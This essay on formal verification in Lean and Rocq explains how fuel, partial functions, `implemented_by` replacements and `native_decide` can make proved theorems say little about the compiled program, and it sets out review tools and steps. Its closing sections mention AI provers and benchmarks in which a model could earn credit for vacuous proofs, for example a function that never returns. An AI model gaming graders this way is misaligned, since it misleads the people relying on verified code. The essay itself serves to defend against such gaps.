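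If a well-typed program could crash after a million nested calls, the interpreter would return `Done Error` when given enough fuel to reach the crash. The theorem excludes that result for every amount of fuel n, so well-typed programs never crash, however long they run. A theorem for n = 100 alone would not exclude a crash that takes more fuel to reach.

Programs in Amin and Rompf's simplest languages always terminate, but the extension with mutable references allows loops. For example, a program can store in a memory cell a function that reads the same cell and calls the function it finds there. For this language, Amin and Rompf prove that the memory's contents match their declared types whether the run finishes or times out. Unlike a theorem limited to returned results, this one also covers runs that return no value.

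Owens and colleagues compare the two kinds of theorem for Core ML, a small functional language with exceptions and references. Using a semantics with a clock, they prove that a well-typed program yields a timeout, an exception or a value of the right type at every clock value. They also define a semantics without a clock, as a relation between programs and results, and prove that if a well-typed program converges to a result, that result is not a failure. They call this second theorem much weaker, because programs that run forever do not satisfy its hypothesis. Its proof takes 330 lines, compared with 200 for the first.

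If the relational version accidentally omits a rule for some kind of crash, a program that crashes that way has no result and looks like one that runs forever. Owens and colleagues need six rules for a single `for` loop in another small language, and they remark that even an expert may struggle to see whether the rules cover every case. An interpreter, by contrast, has to return something in every case. *Big-Stop Semantics* (2025) lists several examples of another line of work, which describes divergence using coinductive definitions, where a derivation can be infinite.

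Owens and colleagues also prove a compiler correct for the language with `for` loops. The compiler always returns code, and for every program that passes a simple syntax check, the code terminates if the source terminates and diverges if the source diverges. A compiler that always failed, or that turned every program into an endless loop, could not satisfy this theorem.

They then extend the language with input and output. A program that loops forever while printing has a finite output at each clock value, and increasing the clock can only extend that output. The semantics takes the limit of these outputs, which may be infinite, so the compiler theorem also covers the output of programs that never terminate.

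### Testing for vacuity

Type soundness alone doesn't rule out a useless interpreter, because one that always timed out would satisfy the theorem for any type system. Three fairly easy checks can detect this kind of vacuity.

The easiest test is to prove that the function succeeds on a concrete input. For the Collatz function, the equation `stepsF 112 27 = Some 111` rules out `never`. It also rules out the version of `stepsF` that stops above 1,000. An example with n = 6 would not rule out that version, because the sequence from 6 only reaches 16. Hard inputs are therefore better than easy ones, and each major branch of the function should have an example. The test cannot be used when the fuel is an axiom with no value, as in CompCert-SSA.

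Proving completeness takes more work but covers every input. For a parser, which turns text into a tree according to a grammar, correctness usually means that any tree it returns is valid. A parser that rejects all text is correct in this sense. *Parsing Parses* defines completeness as the property that the parser succeeds whenever a valid tree exists. The proof assumes that a tree exists, follows the algorithm to a point where it rejects the text, and derives a contradiction. However, the algorithm may not terminate, in which case it never reaches such a point.

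Completeness proofs may also be optional. Menhir, a program that generates parsers from grammars, can produce a Rocq parser with a proof of completeness. According to Inria's *Menhir Reference Manual*, users can switch this proof off, and may have to, because completeness can be proved only if the grammar has no conflicts. Rocq can also take a long time to check the proof for a complex grammar. Someone who relies on such a parser should check whether its author switched the proof off.

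A completeness theorem can be vacuous. Amin and Rompf compare their interpreter with a standard semantics that rewrites an expression step by step. One direction of their theorem states that if e rewrites to e′, then for some n the result of `eval n e` corresponds to e′. But the paper lets `Timeout` correspond to any expression, so the statement as printed is true at n = 0 and would hold even for an interpreter that always times out. They probably intended a stronger statement, because their proof is by induction on the rewriting steps, and taking n = 0 would make the induction unnecessary. Owens and colleagues avoid the problem in the corresponding theorem by requiring that the result is not a timeout.

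Finally, programmers should test the function with the fuel the finished program will use. A proof that `stepsF 112 27` succeeds does not reveal that the program passes only 100 units, but running the program on 27 does. Menhir's Rocq parsers take the logarithm of the maximum number of steps as their fuel, according to the changelog in Debian's copy, which mentions 50 as a possible value. A value of 50 allows 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵. At a billion steps per second, the parser would run for 13 days before using up its fuel.

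## Compiled code that differs from the definition in the logic

Running a function on a hard input, as in the last of those tests, also checks whether the compiled program matches the logical definition, and no theorem covers this. In Lean the two can differ because the compiler works from the source text, not the term that the kernel checks, as the first section explained.

For most functions, both versions come from the same source text and compute the same results unless Lean has a bug, but this is hard to confirm afterwards. In *Trusting native_decide*, a thread started by Voss (2025), Mario Carneiro points out that Lean derives the kernel's term and the compiled code separately from a common intermediate form, which it does not store in its library files. Someone who has only those files can see the term and the compiled code, but not the definition that both came from.

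Programmers can also deliberately make the compiled code differ from the definition in the logic. Lean provides `unsafe`, `implemented_by` and `extern` for this, mainly to make programs faster.

### Unsafe definitions

The keyword `unsafe`, which Lean uses in the hidden code behind a `partial` function, permits more than unrestricted recursion. An unsafe definition does not need an inhabited return type or have to be a function. It may also use operations that Lean forbids elsewhere, such as `unsafeCast`, which gives a value a different type without changing the value, and `ptrEq`, which tests whether two values are the same object in memory.

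Both operations would break the logic if theorems could mention them. A cast could turn a proof of `True` into a proof of `False`. The problem with `ptrEq` is less obvious. In the logic, equal arguments give equal results, so x = y implies

ptrEq x x = ptrEq x y.

In a running program, the left side is true, but the right side is false if x and y are two separate copies of the same list.

In Lean, only unsafe definitions may refer to an unsafe definition, and theorems may not. This rule protects the logic but not the running program. Casting between types that store their data differently can corrupt memory. `unsafeIO` lets a supposedly pure function perform input and output. The Lean Language Reference warns that the compiler may reorder, duplicate or delete calls to `unsafeIO` because it treats their results as pure values.

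### Replacing a function in compiled code

If every caller of an unsafe function had to be unsafe, nobody could prove anything about a program that used one. The attribute `implemented_by`, which Lean also uses for `partial` functions, avoids this. The compiler runs another function, possibly an unsafe one, in place of the one that theorems are about. One of the manual's examples, shown here with some names changed, concerns the type `Fin n`, whose elements are natural numbers below n, each with a proof that it is below n:

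```
unsafe def castFin (items : List (Fin n)) : List Nat :=
  unsafeCast items

@[implemented_by castFin]
def unFin (items : List (Fin n)) : List Nat :=
  items.map Fin.val

theorem unFin_length (items : List (Fin n)) :
    (unFin items).length = items.length := by
  simp [unFin]
```

`Fin.val` returns the number without its proof. Compiled code keeps no proofs, so an element of `Fin 10` and the plain number look the same in memory. `List.map` would go through the whole list without changing any element, while the cast returns the original list immediately.

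The theorem that `unFin` preserves length is about `List.map`. Applying it to the compiled program requires arguing that the cast returns the list unchanged and that the list is already a valid list of numbers. This argument is sound for the way Lean currently stores `Fin`, but it cannot be a Lean theorem because theorems may not mention `castFin`. If a later version of Lean stored `Fin` differently, the file could still compile and the theorem would still hold, but the program might crash.

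Another example compares binary trees. An ordinary comparison has to visit every node, even when both arguments are the same tree in memory. The manual's unsafe function `Tree.fastBEq` first compares the two addresses and returns `true` if they match. Otherwise it compares the contents, and does the same at every level below. Two lines make it available to safe code:

```
@[implemented_by Tree.fastBEq]
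opaque Tree.beq [BEq α] (t1 t2 : Tree α) : Bool
```

Comparing a tree of a million nodes with itself now takes one step. But `Tree.beq` is opaque, like a partial function, so users cannot even prove that it returns `true` when it compares a tree with itself.

Users can still prove statements that hold for every function of this type, and the compiled code can violate some of them. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, "not a number", that is unequal to itself under `==`. Suppose a tree t contains this value, and the same expression is evaluated again to build a separate copy, u. In the logic t = u, so `Tree.beq t t = Tree.beq t u`. The program can return `true` for the first comparison, where the addresses match, and `false` for the second, where it compares the contents. This cannot happen if every element of the tree is equal to itself under `==`.

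A programmer could instead define `Tree.beq` as an ordinary recursive comparison and keep the attribute. Users could then prove that it accepts any tree compared with itself, provided the comparison of elements has the same property. These theorems would be stronger, but they would all apply to the program only if the fast function agrees with the slow one.

### A true theorem and a wrong output

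Nothing forces the replacement to agree with the original. Lean checks that the two functions have the same type and accepts the rest on trust. Here the replacement for the Collatz rule has a minus sign where there should be a plus:

```
def nextWrong (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n - 1

@[implemented_by nextWrong]
def next (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

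theorem next_three : next 3 = 10 := by decide

#eval next 3   -- prints 8
```

The theorem is true and its proof is complete. `#eval` runs the compiled code and prints 8. Neither function is marked `unsafe`, so a search of the file for that keyword would find nothing.

The error spreads to every function that calls `next`. Suppose the tail-recursive `stepsAcc` from the section on partial fixpoints uses this version:

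| Input | What Lean can prove | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `stepsAcc 1 0 = 0` | Returns 0 |
| 3 | `stepsAcc 3 0 = 7` | Returns 4 |
| 27 | `stepsAcc 27 0 = 111` | Never returns |
| 0 | The result is the same for every accumulator | Never returns |

Starting from 27, the wrong rule gives 80, 40, 20, 10, 5, 14, 7 and then 20 again, so the program loops forever. The proof that 27 reaches 1 after 111 applications of `next` remains valid because it is about the definition with the plus sign. Tests on powers of two would not reveal the mistake, since the two rules agree on even numbers.

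Replacements can also supply code for a definition that has none. Lean's classical axioms allow the Collatz count to be defined as the least k for which k applications of `next` take n to 1, or 0 if there is no such k. This definition contains no method for determining whether k exists, so Lean cannot compile it. A programmer can mark it `noncomputable` and attach the simple loop with `implemented_by`. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026), functions that call a definition with a replacement do not themselves need to be marked `noncomputable`.

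With this definition and the correct rule, a user can prove that the count is 0 for n = 1 and 111 for n = 27, and the program returns those numbers. The user can also prove that the count is 0 for n = 0, even though the program never stops on that input. It follows almost immediately from the definition that the count is correct for every n that reaches 1. None of these proofs uses the loop, so they would all remain valid if someone replaced it with a function that always returns 5.

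### Foreign code in Lean and Rocq

The `extern` attribute links a Lean function to code written in another language, usually C. Lean cannot check that the C code matches the definition, because its logic does not model C.

Almost every Lean program depends on such links. Compiled programs add natural numbers by calling C routines for large integers, not by using the recursive definition in the logic. When Meiburg (2025), in *idea*, suggested an option to forbid replacements in certain proofs, Eric Wieser replied that without them one could not add natural numbers. Even the kernel uses a fast arithmetic library for natural numbers. Carneiro noted in Voss's thread that a user's own identical copy of the type would be extremely slow in the kernel, because it would work in unary. He added that the list of operations the kernel treats specially had kept growing, and that this had introduced two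 bugs that made the kernel unsound.

Rocq's counterpart is `Extract Constant`, which specifies the OCaml, Haskell or Scheme code that extraction should use for a Rocq constant. Axioms, such as the endless fuel in CompCert-SSA, have no code of their own, so programmers need this command to supply it. They also use it to speed up ordinary functions. The Rocq manual warns that extraction copies the supplied text into the output without checking it. *Extraction*, a chapter of Software Foundations, represents Rocq's natural numbers by OCaml integers and replaces addition and multiplication with OCaml's operators. It advises against doing the same for subtraction, because 3 − 5 is 0 in Rocq's natural numbers but −2 in OCaml's integers. An extracted function that counts down to zero would, starting from −2, move further from zero at every step. A related command, `Extract Foreign Constant`, links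 to C functions. None of these replacements can affect a Rocq proof, because Rocq does not accept the output of an extracted program as evidence.

### Replacements that come with a proof

Lean's `csimp` attribute also makes the compiler replace one function with another, but it applies to a theorem that the two are equal. The Fibonacci function from the section on well-founded recursion is a good candidate, since it is so slow as written. This version keeps the last two numbers and needs one addition per step:

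```
def fibFrom (n a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  match n with
  | 0     => a
  | m + 1 => fibFrom m b (a + b)

def fibFast (n : Nat) : Nat := fibFrom n 1 1
```

Induction on n shows that

fibFrom (n + 2) a b = fibFrom n a b + fibFrom (n + 1) a b.

`fibFast` satisfies the unfolding equation of `fib`, so the two functions agree on every input. Once the programmer has proved `@fib = @fibFast` and marked the theorem `@[csimp]`, the compiler uses `fibFast` wherever later code calls `fib`, while theorems can still use the simple definition.

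The wrong Collatz rule could not get into a program through `csimp`, because the required theorem, `@next = @nextWrong`, is false. For n = 3, `next` gives 10 and `nextWrong` gives 8. `unFin` could not use `csimp` either, since its theorem would have to mention an unsafe function.

The replacement affects only code that Lean compiles after the theorem, so earlier code may still call the slow version. Lean has an optional check that warns about this. The fix recommended in the warning is to mark the slow definition `noncomputable`, which turns any use of it in earlier code into an error.

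Equality in the logic also doesn't guarantee that two functions have the same running time or terminate on the same inputs. The partial fixpoints `findIndex` and `findIndexLoop` are provably equal, although when no element passes the test, `findIndex` returns `none` and `findIndexLoop` runs forever. A programmer could therefore mark the theorem `@findIndex = @findIndexLoop` as `csimp`, with a complete proof and no axiom beyond Lean's standard ones. In code compiled after that, calls to `findIndex` would run forever when no element passes the test. The equality does ensure that any result the new code returns is correct.

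The proof of a `csimp` theorem is only as trustworthy as the axioms it uses, and the compiler does not record them. When Meiburg proposed keeping `csimp` and forbidding the other replacements, Wieser objected for this kind of reason that `csimp` was unsafe too. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, thought in March 2025 that the problem was fixable but low priority.

### Proof by running the program

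So far a wrong replacement has affected only the program's output. The tactic `native_decide` lets it affect theorems as well.

The `native_decide` tactic runs a test as compiled code, whereas `decide` evaluates it by the rules of the logic. According to Lean's documentation, Lean compiles and runs a Boolean expression without free variables. If the result is `true`, Lean adds an axiom that the expression equals `true`, and the tactic builds its proof from that axiom.

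Functions that do not compute in the kernel make this tactic attractive. Mitra (2025), in *Proofs by computation*, gave the example of a function that finds the first digit of a number:

```
def fstdig (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n < 10 then n else fstdig (n / 10)
```

The compiled program computes `fstdig 7654321` in six divisions and returns 7. But `decide` fails to prove `fstdig 7654321 = 7`, because the function is defined by well-founded recursion and Lean treats it as irreducible. `native_decide` succeeds immediately because it runs the compiled code, which contains no termination proof and is unaffected by reducibility.

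The statement can be proved in other ways. A user can rewrite with the unfolding equation seven times, but doing this by hand is tedious for functions that take thousands of steps. Mitra automated such rewriting with the simplifier, which was faster than `decide` but slower than `native_decide` and required a set of hand-written declarations for each function. A user can also call `decide +kernel`, which evaluates directly in the kernel. The kernel ignores the irreducible mark, so this should work for functions such as `fstdig` from Lean 4.27 onward, the version that introduced a special operator for measures that are natural numbers. A programmer can also add fuel, which makes the recursion structural.

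The temptation is greater when users have fewer alternatives. They have to unfold a partial fixpoint step by step, and they can't unfold a function marked `partial` at all.

A function that loops cannot mislead the tactic by looping, because Lean adds the axiom only after the test has returned `true`. A function with a wrong replacement can. With the faulty `next` from above, both of these theorems go through:

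```
theorem next_by_kernel : next 3 = 10 := by decide
theorem next_by_code   : next 3 = 8  := by native_decide
```

Together they imply 10 = 8, and so `False`. An unintentional mistake in a library's replacement is enough to cause this, if a proof runs that function on an input where the two versions disagree.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, when a proof uses native evaluation, one must also trust every `implemented_by` and `extern` in the libraries. The kernel does not catch mistakes in them, because it takes the result of the computation as an assumption.

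### One axiom per computation

Until 2026, all such proofs relied on one general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which allowed a proof to use the compiled value of any Boolean expression as that expression's value in the logic. The kernel obtained the compiled value by running the compiled code while it checked the proof. The axiom listing also included a second axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`.

In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) criticised this arrangement for hiding what a proof depends on. The general axiom looked the same whether the program used only well-tested code from Lean's own library or a newly written replacement. He described this as trusting an unbounded set of compiler extensions, and posted a short file that proved `False` using definitions that looked harmless on inspection. He and Shreyas Srinivas argued that even in a project where everybody is honest, acceptable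 uses of the axiom make the doubtful ones hard to find.

On 3 February 2026, *Heads up* (Breitner 2026) announced a new design, which Breitner was about to merge as pull request 12217. The tactic now runs the computation itself and asserts the one result it needs as a separate axiom, and the kernel no longer calls the compiler. The change reached users in March with Lean 4.29.0, and the developers have deprecated the general axiom and the machinery behind it.

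Breitner showed the difference on a theorem called `bv_axiomCheck`. Its old axiom listing included `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. The new one has a single entry in their place:

```
bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5
```

The axiom's name includes the names of the theorem and of the tactic that created the axiom, and users can click on it in their editor to jump to where the tactic ran. A theorem that relies on ten native computations may depend on ten such axioms.

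The new axioms are much easier for a reader to judge than the general axiom, which is inconsistent if any replacement differs from its definition on even one input. Each new axiom is about a single expression. The one behind `next_by_code` is false, but the one for `fstdig 7654321 = 7` is true regardless of `next`, and anyone who doubts it can prove the same equation another way.

The redesign does not show which replacements the program used, although Carneiro had asked for this in Meiburg's thread. He explained that `csimp` theorems leave no trace in the compiled result, so a tool that examines the files later cannot recover the list of replacements, and the compiler would have to record it during compilation.

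### The dispute over native evaluation

Henrik Böving, who develops Lean's `bv_decide` tactic, defends native evaluation for its speed. In the discussion *Automated verification of native_decide*, started by GasStationManager (2025), he says it is several orders of magnitude faster than evaluation in the logic, usually for exactly the same code. `bv_decide` proves statements about fixed-width binary numbers by turning them into a large logical formula and passing it to an external solver. The solver returns a certificate that a compiled Lean program checks, so users have to trust the compiled checker but not the solver. The tactic needs native evaluation because certificates can run to hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes, which the kernel could not process.

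Carneiro suspected that the kernel could handle small certificates. Böving answered that the formulas he sees in practice have from hundreds to millions of parts, and that an option for tiny cases would help perhaps one user in a thousand. He also denied that the set of trusted replacements is unbounded for this tactic, saying that it runs only code from Lean's own library, which anyone can review.

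That defence covers programs whose code is fixed and that take only their input from outside. The Lean Language Reference similarly describes specific uses inside honest tactics as generally trustworthy, but warns that unrestricted use can produce invalid proofs.

Opponents doubt that compiled code can easily be kept in agreement with the definitions in the logic. In May 2025 Voss asked Carneiro how confident he was that the replacements in Lean's core library were consistent, and Carneiro replied that they definitely were not. His example was input and output. In the logic, an action that reads a file is a function of the state of the world, so applying it to an earlier state should give the file's earlier contents. The compiled code ignores that argument and reads the current contents. A programmer who reuses an old state can therefore prove a result that differs from what the program returns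 when run.

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, does not allow `native_decide`. In the thread *About native_decide*, started by Moreira-Rosa (2025), Weiyi Wang gave a reason that does not depend on any actual error. He accepted Böving's argument for personal projects, but thought a Mathlib maintainer has to consider that doubts about the library's correctness because of the tactic would spread even if they were unfounded. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, refuses the tactic there too, and admits that he gives up little by doing so because the proof is conceptual rather than computational.

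Several people have proposed compromises. Meiburg's option would have made the tactic fail if the program used `implemented_by` or `extern`. After Wieser's objection about addition, Meiburg suggested permitting `extern` and forbidding only `implemented_by`, but Wieser pointed out that `extern` can imitate `implemented_by`. Carneiro preferred a list of the replacements each proof uses, with those for natural numbers approved in advance.

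A verified compiler would give stronger assurance, because it would come with a proof that compiled code matches the logic. Mirek Olšák considers this realistic in the long term and thinks `native_decide` should eventually be trusted. Böving said that the developers do not want a verified compiler, because they would have to repair the proof whenever they changed the compiler. He would rather add a separate evaluator that people can trust. Rocq has a similar tool, `vm_compute`, a fast evaluator for terms of the logic. Chris Bailey wrote in Mitra's thread that `vm_compute` also greatly enlarges the code one has to trust. He added that his own attempt to adapt a comparable design to Lean gained nothing, because Lean's kernel has to interrupt evaluation too often to infer types and compare terms.

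Some users treat `native_decide` as a temporary aid. Moreira-Rosa used it while developing an automated proof about physical dimensions, then replaced it with a proof that the kernel checks, which was about ten times slower. This seems sensible, since a quick run shows whether a statement is worth the time to prove.

GasStationManager wants to make such replacements routine for proofs written by AI systems. By December 2025, several of these systems, including Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5, were using `native_decide` in their proofs. GasStationManager set up an AI agent that searches for another proof of the same statement without `native_decide`. The agent eventually succeeded on all the proofs tried, which came from Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a few of Kimina Prover's published solutions.

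Those proofs used the tactic mostly for small calculations in base cases, to which Böving's argument about gigabyte certificates hardly applies. Morrison preferred that the owners of such systems turn the tactic off by default, and hoped that new automation would soon let the kernel check these calculations efficiently.

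## What axiom listings and proof checkers reveal

A theorem's axiom listing includes an extra axiom when the proof uses `native_decide` or depends on an admitted termination obligation. The listing doesn't show the use of fuel, `partial` or `implemented_by`, although each can make a theorem establish much less about the program than it seems to. Rechecking the proof with another kernel doesn't reveal them either, so reviewers have to look for them by reading the source and running the program.

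### What the two commands compute

Lean's `#print axioms` starts from a theorem's statement and proof, looks up every definition and lemma that they mention, then everything that those mention, and so on. It prints the axioms it finds along the way. If a lemma used by another lemma ends in `sorry`, the listing therefore includes `sorryAx`. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* has the example of `nextOdd`, a function that takes k and returns whichever of k and k + 1 is odd, with a proof that the result is odd. In an earlier edition, the Lean Language Reference printed its listing:

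```
'nextOdd' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These are the three standard axioms of Lean's logic:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has one.
- `Quot.sound` concerns quotient types, which merge related elements of another type. It makes related elements equal in the quotient.

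A proof by cases on whether a proposition is true usually brings in all three axioms. They are harmless and have little to do with how a program runs. In `nextOdd` they occur only in the proof, which the compiler erases, so the function compiles and returns 5 for both 4 and 5. Any other axiom in the listing needs an explanation.

Lean's `#print axioms` command searches the text of the proof term. It does this outside Lean's logic, as *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) points out, so nobody can state as a Lean theorem that the proof of another theorem avoids an axiom. The listing also describes only one proof of a theorem. A true theorem can list `sorryAx` because its proof uses an unfinished lemma, and the entry disappears once someone finishes the lemma.

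The search also covers the hidden values of opaque constants. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, quotes two opaque functions from Lean's core library whose values mention an axiom only so that `#print axioms` will report it. For a function marked `partial`, however, the hidden value is the element that Lean found for the return type, while the code is elsewhere. A `sorry` in the code can therefore escape the listing. Consider this variant of `above` from the section on partial definitions:

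```
partial def above (n : Nat) : {m : Nat // m > n} :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then ⟨0, sorry⟩ else above n
```

The theorem that the result is greater than n still follows from the return type. Its axiom listing should not include `sorryAx`, because the constant in the theorem does not contain this code. But the program returns 0 for n = 4, so even partial correctness fails. The only indication of the problem is the warning Lean prints when it compiles the definition.

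Rocq's `Print Assumptions` does a similar search. According to Rocq's *Module Assumptions*, it bypasses opacity, so it also searches proofs that end with `Qed`. If it finds nothing, it prints "Closed under the global context". According to the Rocq manual, the command also reports definitions accepted with a check, such as the guard checker, switched off. It would therefore report `boom`, the looping proof of `False` from the first section, although `boom` uses no axiom.

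The program that lists axioms can have bugs. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean versions before 4.23.0 missed axioms that other axioms referred to, so the listing for a proof by `native_decide` could omit `Lean.trustCompiler`. A listing can also become outdated if a library changes after a review. A programmer can catch this by storing the expected listing in the file with `#guard_msgs`, which reports an error if a later version of the proof uses different axioms.

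### Constructs that leave no trace

The table shows which of the methods covered so far a reviewer can detect automatically. An independent kernel is a separately written program that checks the same proofs as Lean's own kernel. The second column concerns Lean. In the first two columns, "no" means the check passes and reports nothing unusual.

| Construct | Does the axiom listing show it? | Does an independent kernel show it? | What inspection shows it? |
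|---|---|---|---|
| Well-founded recursion, all obligations proved | No | No | Read the measure, and any guards or default values in the body |
| Admitted obligation | Yes, as `sorryAx` in Lean or under the obligation's name in Rocq | Only if it also compares the axioms with a permitted list | Look for `sorry` or `Admit Obligations`, and for Lean's warning |
| `partial def` | No | No | Use `#print`, which shows an opaque constant, or look for the keyword |
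| Partial fixpoint | No | No | Look for `partial_fixpoint`, then check what the result means if the recursion never ends |
| Fuel | No, unless the fuel is itself an axiom | No | Find the extra argument and the value returned at zero |
| Domain predicate | No | No | Find the extra proof argument or hypothesis |
| `implemented_by` or `extern` | No | No | Search the source for the attributes, and run the program |
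| `native_decide` | Yes, one axiom per computation since Lean 4.29.0 | Only if it also compares the axioms with a permitted list | Use `#check` on the axiom to see what it states |

An axiom listing shows what a proof assumes. It lists no axiom for `partial`, fuel or `implemented_by`, because none of them makes anything new provable. A theorem about a `partial` function has to hold for every function of the same type, fuel is an ordinary argument of a structurally recursive function, and `implemented_by` changes only what the compiler runs.

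Three theorems from earlier sections would all have clean listings:

- `steps_zero` states that some r equals `steps 0`. The program never returns on 0.
- `never_correct` states that every number returned by `never` is right. The function returns no numbers.
- `next_three` states that `next 3 = 10`. The program prints 8.

All three theorems are true, and their axiom listings correctly show no problems, but a clean listing is not evidence about the program.

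In answer to Gallicchio, Carneiro suggested modifying a copy of the `#print axioms` code to list the opaque constants that a definition depends on. An add-on command called `#print opaques` now prints such a list. It includes partial functions that a program might run and omits those that occur only in proofs. It would not report `next`, which is an ordinary definition with a replacement attached.

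### Levels of checking in Lean

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes four levels of checking and recommends choosing among them by how much you trust the author. An honest author is trying to produce a valid proof but may make mistakes or use buggy tactics, while a malicious one tries to mislead the reader or exploit the system. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

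According to the manual, checking for the editor's blue double check marks next to a theorem is enough for everyday work. They mean Lean could interpret the statement and the kernel accepted a proof of it. This protects against unfinished proofs and buggy tactics, but only in the theorem itself. If a library defines `steps` with an admitted obligation, and another file uses the contradictory equation for `steps` to prove `steps 27 = 5`, the theorem still gets its check marks because the `sorry` is in the library.

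Printing the axioms reveals this, along with any axiom a library author added. The reader still has to trust that the library authors were honest and that the statement means what it appears to mean.

The next level is lean4checker, which reads a project's compiled files and rechecks their declarations with the kernel. It guards against bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted, and against code that adds a theorem without having it checked. With the option `--fresh`, it rechecks the imported files too. According to the Lean Language Reference, the tool has come with Lean as `leanchecker` since Lean 4.28.0.

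Readers still need the axiom listing after rechecking a proof, because the kernel accepts proofs that use `sorryAx`. For this reason, Wieser (2025), in *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, asked for an option to forbid axioms beyond the standard ones. Also, lean4checker cannot protect a reader whose machine has already run malicious code, which can happen as soon as someone builds the project.

### Comparator and independent kernels

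The manual's highest level uses comparator, a tool that Lean's developer, the Lean FRO, built for cases where the author may be actively cheating. The reviewer states the theorem in a trusted file, called the challenge, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The author supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof.

*Comparator* builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the reviewer's machine, and exports the result. It then makes three checks:

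1. Every definition that the theorem's statement uses, directly or indirectly, is the same in both files.
2. The proof uses only axioms on a list that the reviewer has permitted.
3. Lean's kernel accepts the solution, as does the independent kernel nanoda if the reviewer has enabled it.

The first check prevents a solution from proving an easier theorem under the same name, for example by changing what a symbol in the statement means. Henrik Böving, who developed comparator, explained in *FRO's new verifier*, a thread started by Rute (2025), that the comparison is syntactic, so definitions that merely compute the same values do not count as the same. He reported that checking a recent proof took 20 seconds on one processor core.

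Nanoda, a proof checker written in Rust, protects against bugs in Lean's kernel. Bailey (2024) announced that it was up to date with Lean 4 and could restrict which axioms a proof may use. A second kernel is a worthwhile precaution. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists several fixes for soundness bugs, which can let a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. At least two of these bugs affected people who used comparator without an additional checker such as nanoda.

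Independent kernels cannot confirm a proof by native evaluation because they do not have Lean's compiler. They can only accept the result as an axiom or reject it. Mathlib's daily nanoda check permits `Lean.trustCompiler`, but this is harmless because the axiom states only `True` and nanoda cannot run compiled code.

A human has to check the challenge, because comparator does not. Rute expected many challenges to contain mistakes and pointed out that many proofs come without a challenge. He suggested restating the theorem independently and using the original proof to prove the new version. Böving warned against generating the challenge automatically from an untrusted solution, because comparator depends on the challenge being correct.

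The problem is greater when the challenge leaves a definition open for the solution to fill in. *Comparator*'s documentation gives the example of a challenge to settle the Riemann hypothesis by defining a proposition and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solution can define the proposition as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Similarly, if a programming challenge asks for a function and a proof that every number it returns is right, a function like `never` is a valid solution. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a human, for challenges with open definitions.

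Comparator's guarantees also do not cover compiled code. *SafeVerify*, an earlier tool by GasStationManager that also compares two files, goes a little further and rejects any definition marked `partial` or `unsafe` in either file. Such a function could loop forever and still have the required type. The rule does not mention partial fixpoints, which can also loop, and it applies only to the two files, not to the libraries they import. SafeVerify does not check for `implemented_by` or `extern`. Its documentation suggests searching the source text for these, because they are hard to find in compiled files.

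### A procedure for reviewers

Suppose a reviewer receives the theorem `stepsAcc 27 0 = 111` in a file that defines `stepsAcc` as a partial fixpoint and attaches the faulty `nextWrong` to `next`. The theorem is true, its axiom listing is clean, and both kernels should accept it. The following steps show what it establishes about the program.

1. List the definitions named in the theorem, and then the definitions they call. Here these are `stepsAcc` and `next`. In Rocq, `Print All Dependencies` produces the list. In Lean, a reader can follow the names in the source and use `#print` on each. A function may also inherit an endless loop from a library, as `min` inherits one from `find`, so the list should not stop at the edge of the file.

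2. See how each function was defined, using the table above. `next` is an ordinary definition without recursion. `stepsAcc` is a partial fixpoint that returns a plain number, so a statement about its value does not by itself show that the program returns. For a well-founded function, check whether a guard has changed what it computes, as in `stepsDown`. For one with fuel, check what it returns at zero.

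3. Search the source for `implemented_by`, `extern`, `csimp` and `unsafe`, including the libraries that the functions call. `csimp` is attached to a theorem, so it may be far from the function it replaces. Carneiro has shown that inspecting the definitions afterwards with commands such as `#print` can miss such a replacement. In practice, a reviewer has to accept some of them, such as Lean's own arithmetic, and concentrate on the rest. In this file the search finds `nextWrong`, and comparing the two definitions reveals the minus sign. In a Rocq project, the corresponding command to look for is `Extract Constant`.

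4. Read the theorem's hypotheses. This one has none, but it covers only the input 27. If a theorem requires a result of `some r`, a proof that the input is in the domain, or a particular amount of fuel, look for a second theorem showing that the requirement is met on the inputs that matter. If there is none, apply the tests for vacuity from the section on theorems that apply only when a result is returned.

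5. Run the compiled function on sample inputs, with a time limit and with the fuel that the finished program will use. The samples should include 0, 1 and at least one hard input. Here the program does not return on 27, which could mean that it is slow or that it loops. A small odd input settles the matter, because `stepsAcc 3 0` returns 4, while the unfolding equation proves that the value is 7.

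## Recursion in benchmarks of model-written verified code

Several benchmarks require language models to write a program and a proof that it is correct. A script grades the answers, so nobody applies the previous section's review steps to each one. If the way a function recurses makes its theorem weaker than it looks, only the benchmark's template and rules can stop the model from getting credit.

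### What the benchmarks ask for

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, adapted 161 short programming problems for Lean from HumanEval, a collection of Python exercises. The model first turns an English description into a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then writes the function and proves that it satisfies the reference. Lean has to accept both proofs. The reference specifications look like this, here for a function on lists:

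```
def problem_spec (implementation : List Int → List Int)
    (l : List Int) :=
  let spec (result : List Int) := ...
  -- program termination
  ∃ result, implementation l = result ∧ spec result
```

The dots stand for the property that the result should have. The theorem to prove is `problem_spec implementation l` for every list `l`.

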